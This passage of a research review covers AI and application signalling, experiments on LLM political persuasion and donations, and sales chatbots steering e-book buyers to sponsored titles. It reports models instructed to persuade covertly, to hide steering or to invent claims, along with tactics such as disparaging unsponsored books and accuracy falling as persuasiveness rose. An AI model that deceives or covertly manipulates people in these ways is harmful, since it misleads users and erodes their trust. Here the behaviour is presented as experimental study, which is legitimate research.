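| Free | 16.7 and 0 | 1.7 | 0 | Yes |

Strong applicants lose from AI at all of these prices, and they lose most when AI is free. They are better off being indistinguishable from other applicants than having to write a letter of quality 16.7 to set themselves apart.

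Competition may also never develop. If each company must first pay to develop its tool, a second company may stay out because it expects that a price war would prevent it from recovering that expense. The first company can then keep the prices it prefers, including prices that hide ability.

### How AI can waste effort while ability stays visible

Vaccari judges whether society gains by adding up the effort of writing and editing, the computing, the cost of developing the tools and providing the trials, and the harm from inaccurate assessments. Subscription payments cancel out because they only move money from one party to another. In the model, a better letter is valuable only for what it reveals about the applicant.

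Society can therefore be worse off even when the employer judges everyone correctly. When AI is free in the example above, a strong applicant's effort rises from 5 to 8.3, but the employer learns only what she would have learned anyway. AI reduces the effort needed to produce each unit of quality, but it also makes strong applicants easier to imitate, so they need to produce more units. Welfare falls if the extra quality uses more resources than AI saves by making production easier.

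A company can even profit from making this worse. When letters separate strong applicants from weak ones, only the strong applicants buy assistance. Making the tool easier for weak applicants still raises the quality that strong applicants need, so they buy more AI. Vaccari gives a numerical example with two companies, one of which improves its tool for both groups. The required quality rises by about 17% and the resources spent on signalling by about 3%, on top of the cost of the improvement. The company makes money, although the employer could already tell the two groups apart. Society would have done best to keep the old tools, but in this example it is still better off than with no AI, because total spending stays below what letters written without AI would have required.

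Letters also have uses outside the model. An applicant who researches an employer for her letter may learn whether she wants the job, and that part of the effort isn't wasted.

### Why more verification can reduce information

If an employer can no longer learn much from letters, they can ask for hard evidence instead. Suppose a work trial takes a strong applicant a quarter of the effort it takes a weak one. A trial that takes a weak applicant 10 units of effort, and a strong one 2.5, is enough to separate the two groups on its own. Nobody then needs an impressive letter, and the market for AI assistance with letters disappears. If the employer can only offer trials that take a weak applicant 4 units, the letter has to require the other 6. In Vaccari's model, strong applicants who want to stand out use as much hard evidence as they can before they put any effort into the letter.

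Short trials can backfire because the AI company responds to them. Vaccari constructs a market in which 95% of applicants are strong. With no trials, the company earns most by selling to strong applicants, who need an impressive letter, and the employer can tell strong applicants from weak ones. Then an outside rule requires the employer to offer trials that provide 90% of the deterrence needed against imitators. Strong applicants now need only a modest letter and would buy little AI. The company can earn more by helping weak applicants blend in with strong ones, so it changes its technology and prices, and all applicants send the same letter and complete the same trial.

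The employer's average squared error in judging ability rises from 0 to 0.0475, on a scale where the gap between weak and strong is 1. This equals 0.95 × 0.05, the error she would make if she ignored the applications and assumed that everyone had average ability. If trials had fully revealed ability, the error would have stayed at 0.

An employer who foresaw this would not choose to expand her trials, so the result applies to requirements that someone else imposes, such as a regulator or a professional body. Vaccari proves that such markets can exist but does not show that they are common. In another illustration of the model, which has a single fixed technology, longer trials move the market from pooling to partial pooling, where only some weak applicants imitate the strong, and then to full separation.

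Even where longer trials help, the company's response can undo part of the gain. Suppose half the applicants in a market are strong, the company profits only from selling to weak ones, and trials provide 64% of the deterrence against imitators. Vaccari's formulas imply that 80% of those who send the standard application are strong. If trials provided 81% of the deterrence and the company changed nothing, that share would rise to 97%. But the company responds by making the standard letter less demanding, which attracts more weak applicants, and the share rises only to 90%. An employer who expects this has less reason to pay for longer trials.

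### What the reader wants from the message

Applicants in Vaccari's model are permanently strong or weak. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), which Vaccari names as the closest work, workers build skills over a career and trade what they produce, and an industry sells AI by the token. In this model, cheaper AI production can also raise the performance a worker needs to stand out, so that result does not depend on fixed ability. The amount of extra effort that is socially wasteful may differ, though, since people who work harder to impress an employer may become better at the job.

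According to Vaccari, Jungbauer's *Better Applications, Worse Matching* (2026) shows that applications can improve while the matching of people to jobs gets worse. An employer who receives better application letters than last year therefore can't conclude that she is hiring better people.

AI is more likely to improve communication when readers care about what a message contains. Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, compares two models. In the first, senders work to make a message stand out and readers work to absorb it. AI can reduce both kinds of effort, which generally improves outcomes, although readers may end up worse off. In the second, the message serves only as a signal, and AI may hinder communication by making high-quality messages harder to pick out.

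A customer who asks how long a laptop's battery lasts needs only a correct answer, which is just as useful to her if it took no effort to write. With many other messages, the writer's effort matters even to a reader who wants only the content. In a later essay, *Do we like to read what AI writes?*, Gans describes this effort as "proof of work", which signals to people with little time that a text is worth reading. Someone deciding whether to open a forty-page proposal, for example, is judging how much effort the writer put into it.

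### Good writing as an unfair test

Spence's example assumes that strong applicants find it easier to write good letters, but this isn't true for many people. A strong applicant who works in her second language might need 3 units of effort for each unit of quality. A letter of quality 5 would take her 15 units of effort, so she wouldn't send one, and the employer would take her for weak. If free AI cut her effort to 0.5 units per unit of quality, the same as for other strong applicants, she could send a letter of quality 16.7 for 8.3 units of effort. She would be 1.7 units better off, and the employer would no longer miss her. The strong applicants who always wrote well would be 3.3 units worse off than before.

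Fourie argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that how hard a scholar finds it to write in English has nothing to do with how good her evidence is, so researchers who write in a second language should gain most from AI. Fourie finds that studies of manuscripts fit this pattern, but they measure how much people produce, not how well they argue. Vaccari cites some evidence from hiring. Wiles and colleagues (2025) found that an older, non-generative writing aid increased jobseekers' chances of being hired, and they found no evidence that employers were less satisfied afterwards.

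Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out when AI makes judgements of applicants more accurate. In their model,

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance.

Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't help the reader tell people apart. The reader's average squared error is (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch. AI's effect on this error depends on how much it boosts the pitch at each level of expertise.

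Take the values that Cowgill and colleagues use for an illustration, with a variance of 1 for expertise and for chance and 2 for the boost, and let c be the covariance between expertise and the boost. Without AI, ρ² is 1/2. With AI,

ρ² = (1 + c)² ÷ (4 + 2c).

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, c is 0 and ρ² falls to 1/4, so the average error rises from 0.5 to 0.75. AI improves accuracy only if c is above about 0.62, which means a correlation of at least 0.44 between expertise and the boost. So an AI that helps experts only slightly more than others still makes selection worse, because the reader can't tell how much help each writer received.

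Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote pitches for jobs or start-ups. Each wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the text. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert. They knew which pitches had come from ChatGPT users.

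The pitches got slightly better and more alike. Evaluators found it harder to tell who the experts were, though they were no more likely to take people for experts. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that errors rose by 4–9%, a range based on the evaluators' uncertainty and the logarithm of their squared errors. The average squared error rose by only 0.003, from 0.30, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Evaluators still behaved as if they had learned less from the pitches, offering an average of $39.37 for further evidence such as a background check, up from $37.27.

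Across all writers, AI helped non-experts slightly more than experts. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in two field experiments on cover letters, where the weakest applicants' letters improved most. These improvements did not lead to more interviews, because they were mostly in the standardised parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less.

Cowgill and colleagues found the reverse among writers from countries where English is not a main language. ChatGPT helped the experts significantly more, and evaluators judged this group more accurately when its members could use ChatGPT. One possible reason is that experts already know their industry's terms in English, so they can guide the model and notice its mistakes. But everyone in the study knew enough English to follow the instructions, so the experiment did not test people for whom writing in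 English is hardest.

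## Experiments on beliefs: how far AI moves people and why

Measuring how far a conversation with an LLM shifts someone's opinion takes experiments. Most have used political questions, because researchers can pick almost any policy, have a model argue for it, and ask people how much they agree before and afterwards.

Much of the best evidence comes from three sets of UK experiments that Kobi Hackenburg led or co-led at Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. All three recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and several researchers worked on more than one set. The results are therefore less independent of one another than results from separate teams would be.

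### Training, instructions and size

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 LLMs, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

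Conversation worked better than a fixed text. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.9 points more. The researchers also randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and whether it had personal information about the participant. They estimated these gains:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
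| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.4 |

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. They differ in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points expected from the trend for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

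Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and the system sent the one with the highest score. Their preprint reports that this raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, at least as good as the older GPT-4o. Anyone can download and modify a Llama model, so a persuader doesn't need a leading AI company's permission or its most expensive product. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

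The model's instructions also mattered. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6, or 27% more. Two techniques from human campaigning did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. They may work better when a person uses them.

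### More claims, fewer of them true

The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the difference in persuasion between instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation and found that instructions that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

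That leaves more than half unexplained. In open models, using a second model to pick the best reply added 2.3 points of persuasion but only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, so the second model must have been selecting for more than the number of claims, perhaps for more relevant claims or a better tone.

The researchers used an LLM with web search to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

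- The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when it had orders to use facts, and 78% of the time otherwise.
- GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The newer GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one.

The researchers also looked at the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instructions and personal information. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

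The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. One large Llama model that was told to make things up also became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. The models that imitated successful conversations provide better evidence. They became 4.9 points more accurate and lost no persuasiveness, which suggests that holding models to the truth need not make them much less persuasive.

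### AI against skilled persuaders

A seller considering replacing staff with a chatbot needs to know how it compares with skilled persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with four groups: people recruited at random from the public, the top 87 or so of 1,154 competitors in a four-round tournament, 19 professional canvassers hired from a UK fundraising firm, and the 56 elite debaters. Participants typed to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI system.

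| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift against control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | Eight hours' paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

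The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. AI's lead over them was 4.6 points when the researchers pooled AI results from three experiments, and 6.0 points when they used only the AI systems that ran alongside the debaters. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to someone from one of the human groups.

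The researchers found no one as persuasive as AI when they estimated people's effects individually instead of averaging them. The highest of their 318 estimates, which count some debaters twice, was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for AI.

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

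Slowing the AI down was more effective. In another arm of the experiment, AI systems held to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed did 4.2 points worse than unrestricted ones. This eliminated their lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from the amount of information it can deliver. Participants' ratings support this. When the AI had to write more slowly and produce less text, ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7.

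The number of claims fits this account less well. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims per conversation, an increase of about 1.6, which implies that they went from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Skilled people therefore seem to persuade more with each claim, and AI's advantage seems to come from making so many. If so, AI may be little more persuasive than a good human writer where space is limited, as in a text message or a one-page letter, although it would still be far cheaper.

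The experiment also favoured AI in some ways. The researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the canvassers and debaters had to type every reply, whereas a salesperson can normally paste in a prepared answer. The conversations were also all in writing. People can give information much faster by speaking than by typing, and AI may not have the same edge in spoken or face-to-face conversations.

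### Why a pooled estimate found no difference

These results seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which combined the results of seven studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The studies had 17,422 participants and included 12 comparisons between LLMs and people. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 SD in favour of LLMs, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On an opinion scale with an SD of 28 points, even the top of that interval would be less than 3 points.

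But the average combines very different experiments. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the 12 comparisons used a single fixed message, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before AI companies had released most of the models that competed against the debaters. The average is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive newer models are in long conversations.

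When Hölbling and colleagues analysed the AI model, the format and the topic together, AI did about half a standard deviation worse relative to human persuaders in single messages than in conversations. This agrees with the direct comparison in the *Science* paper, but the analysis estimates six numbers from only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that, with so few results, the analysis may be fitting noise.

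### From opinions to donations and signatures

A business usually wants to change people's opinions only to get them to do something. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment on charitable giving, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant talked to a canvasser, an AI system or a control chatbot, then received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity.

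The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave donated more. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers had told it to explain what individual donations achieve. People rated it higher than the canvassers on every form of persuasion they were asked about, including emotional appeal.

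The sums participants could give were very small. AppcoUK recorded £824,297 from 22,583 donors, an average of about £36.50 each, which is some 36 times the most that anyone could give in the experiment. Participants were also giving away money they had just received. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI is just as good at raising larger sums of people's own money, though it may be.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI systems argued for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. Participants could then sign the petition on a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The researchers counted only those who finished. Compared with a chat about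 a neutral topic, the persuasive conversation increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for the petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments increased it by 20.6. A model that could choose among all the methods did best, with an increase of 23.7 points.

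Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between a method's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). These are too few conditions to rule out a relationship. By a standard formula, a correlation of 0.05 from 15 points is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. The evidence on learning is stronger. Where participants felt they had learned more, their opinions had moved further (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but they were no more likely to sign.

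One likely reason is that the conversations changed opinions mainly among participants who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did. Supporters already agree, but may need a push to act. Similarly, a shop might gain most from customers who already like a product but haven't bought it yet.

The petition experiments also come close to manipulation. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade people, and some of the methods appealed to people's wish to be consistent or their fear of regret. Participants learned the purpose only afterwards.

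### How much tailoring adds

Tailoring should help if different people need different arguments, as Schwartzstein and Sunderam's two investors do. Giving a model personal information made it much more persuasive in some experiments, but only very slightly more persuasive in the largest. Differences in what the experiments compared and how many people took part explain most of this disagreement.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people debated either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received personal information about the participant. The odds that participants moved towards their opponent's side were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. For GPT-4 without the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from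 zero. Many readers took these results as proof that tailoring works.

But both figures compare GPT-4 with a human. Measuring the effect of the personal information requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. The paper at first reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 49% increase in the odds, with a confidence interval from −3% to 128%, so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all. Human debaters did no better with personal information, and possibly did worse.

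The interval is wide because the groups were small. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), describes 150 debates in each condition, with 820 people in all. By contrast, the experiments in the *Science* paper involved tens of thousands of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three forms of tailoring:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it.
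- They trained models on conversations that came with such information, along with details such as age, education and party.
- They used the same information to pick the most promising reply.

Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect that was 8.5 points without it. No tailoring method in any of the experiments added more than a point.

A small experiment can't settle the question, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that, after allowing for people's initial opinions, their final answers have a standard deviation of 15 points. An experiment with 150 people in each of two groups would then have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points with the same probability would take about 19,000 people in each group. If the true gain is 0.43 points, the small experiment could show a statistically significant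 gain only if it measured one of at least 3.4 points, about eight times the true figure. Small studies that report a clear benefit are therefore likely to exaggerate it.

The other reason for the disagreement is that the baselines differ. An LLM in conversation can tailor its argument to what the person writes, even without a profile. If someone objects to a policy's cost, the model can talk about cost. The 0.43 points are only the added effect of having information about the person in advance. The writer of a fixed message has no replies to adapt to, so a profile could help more.

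Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to suit a reader's psychological profile in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. These messages influenced readers more than messages that were not personalised. The seven sub-studies included 1,788people in total, an average of about 255 each. The result may well be right for written messages, but with samples of that size the true gain could be much smaller than the measured one.

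Results also depend on what researchers ask participants. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 440 people in one study and 804 in another read real political advertisements from Facebook and rated how persuasive they seemed. Ratings were higher when an advertisement suited how open the reader was to new experiences, but people can find an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

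Giving a model personal information can make it less persuasive. In *Tailored Truths*, an LLM debater with personal information persuaded people less than one without it, though a system that combined personal information with invented statistics did best. The personalised debater may have written more about the person and less about the argument.

The best estimate for political conversations is that a profile adds about half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that tailoring can work only to the extent that different people respond to different arguments, and their results suggest that most people respond to similar ones. This may be less true of products, since two people who find the same argument about prison sentences convincing may still want different features in a laptop. The small political effect therefore doesn't show that a shop would gain little from its customers'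 data.

### What paid, attentive participants can show

Some of AI's effect on beliefs lasted into later surveys, so it is unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked to AI systems, debaters and other persuaders five to ten months earlier. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect on donations had also disappeared when people received another £1 after about four and a half months.

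Some opinions therefore changed, but most of the change wore off. This fading matters less to someone who needs an immediate decision, such as a salesperson closing a deal, than to someone who wants lasting loyalty. None of the experiments tested whether repeated conversations keep the effect going.

Random assignment makes these studies good at showing which version of a model persuades better. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that such comparisons should apply beyond their sample, because earlier research found that paid online participants respond to treatments much as representative samples do. But the petition experiments show that the methods that change opinions most may not be the ones that change actions most. A company that picks its sales chatbot by asking people how much they like the product could miss the one that sells the most.

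The size of the effects is harder to generalise beyond the experiments. Participants had agreed to talk for several minutes and were paid about £12 an hour, whereas hardly anyone who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement for a paid chat took part. Participants also heard only one side, from a stranger, and had little to lose if they were wrong. Kalla's eight-week covert trial had far less effect than a single open conversation. But the models in these experiments are older than GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so the figures may understate how much current models can persuade a willing listener.

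Participants also had little reason to distrust their partner. In the contest with the debaters, they weren't told whether they were talking to a machine, and nobody warned them about its motives. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such a warning. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. The researchers first told some of them that ChatGPT was politically biased against their side, and it persuaded those people less than the others.

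## Experiments on buying: AI as salesperson and adviser

A shop's chatbot can increase a product's sales by matching customers to something that suits them better or by steering them away from rival products. Suppose a customer wants a laptop for editing video. The chatbot might find her one that handles long videos well, when she would otherwise have bought a worse one or given up. Or it might talk her into a laptop because the maker pays the shop a commission, which takes the sale from another maker and may leave her worse off. The laptop's sales figures look the same in both cases, so researchers need to know what would have suited the buyer, or else choose which products to promote independently of buyers' tastes.

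### Steering readers towards sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. The system marked a random fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so sponsored books suited readers no better than the others on average. Readers who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, and any lasting excess over 20% is diversion.

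Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search with placement:** a search engine put two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten.
- **Chat with placement:** an LLM fetched five books at a time, showed the sponsored one first and described them all neutrally.
- **Persuasion:** the chat looked the same, but the LLM had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- **Labelled persuasion:** the LLM had the same aim, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on them.
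- **Hidden persuasion:** the LLM had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

For each person who chatted, the researchers picked one of five LLMs at random: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search with placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
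| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With a search engine, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that had not been told to persuade, 26.8% did, a small difference that could easily be chance. When the chatbot was told to persuade, the share rose to 61.2%. If 26.8% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, persuasion changed the choice of nearly half of the rest. Results did not differ significantly between the five models, two of which, DeepSeek and Qwen, anyone can download.

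Salvi and colleagues built the detection score from two questions. They asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said no scored zero. The others named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Someone who named two books, one of them sponsored, scored 50%. The figure in the table is the average for everyone in the group.

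In the persuasion group, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, so the score is 0.223 × 0.801, or 17.9%. It is low because few people noticed bias, though those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting. The same calculation in reverse implies that about 12% of the search group also reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce. Persuasion therefore raised the share of people who reported bias by only about ten percentage points.

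### Why hiding the sales pitch weakened it

The chatbots sold the sponsored books largely by making the others seem worse. In the persuasion group, they attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. They tied sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes 65 points more often, and wrote 67 more words about them. They relied little on lies, since demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common for sponsored books.

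To avoid notice, a chatbot has to treat the books more evenly, which makes it sell less. When it was told to avoid notice, the gap between books fell from 42 points to 8 for flat descriptions, from 65 to 33 for personal appeals, and from 55 to 38 for caveats. The extra length fell from 67 words to 29.

Salvi and colleagues estimated how much of the lost persuasion these changes explain. Conversations in which the chatbot described only the unsponsored books flatly were 18.9 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than those in which it treated both kinds alike. Hiding shrank the gap in flat descriptions between the two kinds of book by 34 points, so this tactic accounts for about 6.4 (0.34 × 18.9) of the 20.5 points of lost persuasion. Together, the eleven tactics analysed account for 11.8 points. Adding measures of wording, such as length, leaves 1.7 points unexplained.

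These figures are only associations, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. For example, a model may write more about a sponsored book when the reader already seems to like it. Researchers could measure how much each tactic matters by running an experiment in which they instruct models to use or avoid it.

A seller might still prefer hidden persuasion, even though it was weaker. It led participants to choose sponsored options twice as often as they would have by chance, and only 14.6% of them noticed any bias.

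### Why the label made so little difference

The warning and label together were associated with a 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The published standard errors are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. Even a fall of 12.5 points would have left almost half the participants choosing a sponsored book. The comparison is also slightly weaker than a randomised one, because Salvi and colleagues recruited the unlabelled group in January 2026 and the labelled group in February.

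Labelling the sponsored book did little to change the models' tactics, and they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A sceptical reader could use the label to discount the praise for that book, but she could not work out what an impartial adviser would have written about the other four. On a page of search results, by contrast, she can skip the labelled items, and the descriptions of the others are the same as they would have been without the sponsorship.

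Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice, which would explain why the detection score reached only 35.1% among people who had received a warning. The score may also understate what they knew. A participant could have seen which books had the label, thought the chatbot had described them fairly, and scored zero by answering that she had noticed no bias. Labels on other kinds of message have had different effects, so this result is specific to a chatbot that both advises and sells.

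### What the buyers lost

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion really convinced people, since they would otherwise have taken the cash more often.

The test can detect only some kinds of harm. Suppose the chatbot talks a reader into a book worth $2 to her when she would otherwise have found one worth $4. She has lost $2, but the test misses the loss because she would keep either book. It detects a loss only when the book she ends up with is worth less than a dollar to her. Participants also decided before reading the book, so their choice reflected how good they expected it to be, and the chatbot had just spent several minutes raising that expectation.

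The stakes were low as well. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, so a book picked at random was unlikely to be terrible, and participants did not pay for it. A sponsored pension or laptop could be much worse than the best choice.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasion groups, by 3.2 points in the chat with placement, and by 1.2 points in the search group, though this last drop could be due to chance. Roughly 35% of people in the persuasion groups had kept the book at first, so about one in seven of them changed their minds. Some may have realised that they didn't much want the book, and others may have been annoyed at the trick.

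Chat users were more satisfied with the shopping than search users, but no more confident that the book was right for them. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an adviser has helped. Similarly, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found in *The Bots of Persuasion* that a charity chatbot's personality changed people's trust in it but not their decisions about donating.

The sellers of unsponsored books lost more clearly, as their share of choices fell from 73.2% in the chat with placement to 38.8% in the chat with persuasion. In a real market, each would have a strong reason to pay for promotion too. If all of them paid, the chatbot could no longer favour anyone, and readers would choose much as they did before, but the platform would have collected a fee from every seller.

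### Sales chatbots in real shops

In the e-book study, the researchers made promotion independent of quality. Real shops usually want to sell whatever a customer will buy, so they have more reason to use chatbots that find a good match. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials run between September 2023 and June 2024 at one of the world's largest cross-border online retailers.

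In the chatbot trial, 44,614 customers asked a pre-purchase question about one of the retailer's own products. Two-thirds got an AI chatbot, and the rest got an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable, which was the retailer's normal practice. The chatbot increased spending by 16.3%, or 27 cents per customer, with a range of about 5% to 28% implied by the standard error. About 7.3% of customers bought something with the chatbot, compared with about 6.0% without it, but the average buyer spent no more.

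Part of this gain might have arisen because the notice discouraged some people from buying. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents, and found no significant difference in sales. Sales were 11.5% higher with a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person than with human agents alone, though this estimate is less certain. Most of the retailer's gain came from answering questions it had never paid anyone to answer.

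Several results suggest that AI helped customers find what they wanted. They did not return purchases more often, and customers who had used the chatbot gave, if anything, slightly better ratings. In another trial, the retailer used AI only to translate and clarify search queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. This changed which products customers saw without adding any sales talk, and spending still rose by 2.9%. New and less active customers responded most across the trials, as one would expect if the tools made an unfamiliar site easier to use, though inexperienced shoppers may also be easier to persuade.

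Fang and colleagues did not have the chatbot's conversations, so they could not separate the effect of information from that of persuasion. Disappointed customers may also keep a cheap item bought from abroad because returning it is too much trouble. Some of the extra sales may have come from other shops. The trial compared customers of one retailer, so purchases they would have made elsewhere count as gains. If every retailer installs a similar chatbot, that part of the gain will largely cancel out. One member of the research team worked for the retailer, and two others were consultants to it.

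The models in those trials are now old. In the largest recent trial, *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales chatbot that his own company makes and sells, on 100 websites between May and September 2026. He reports 10.0% more revenue per visitor with Javo than with no chatbot. On sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of the people who talked to Javo bought something or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to staff, and each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. The retailer's chatbot had also sold about as well as human agents.

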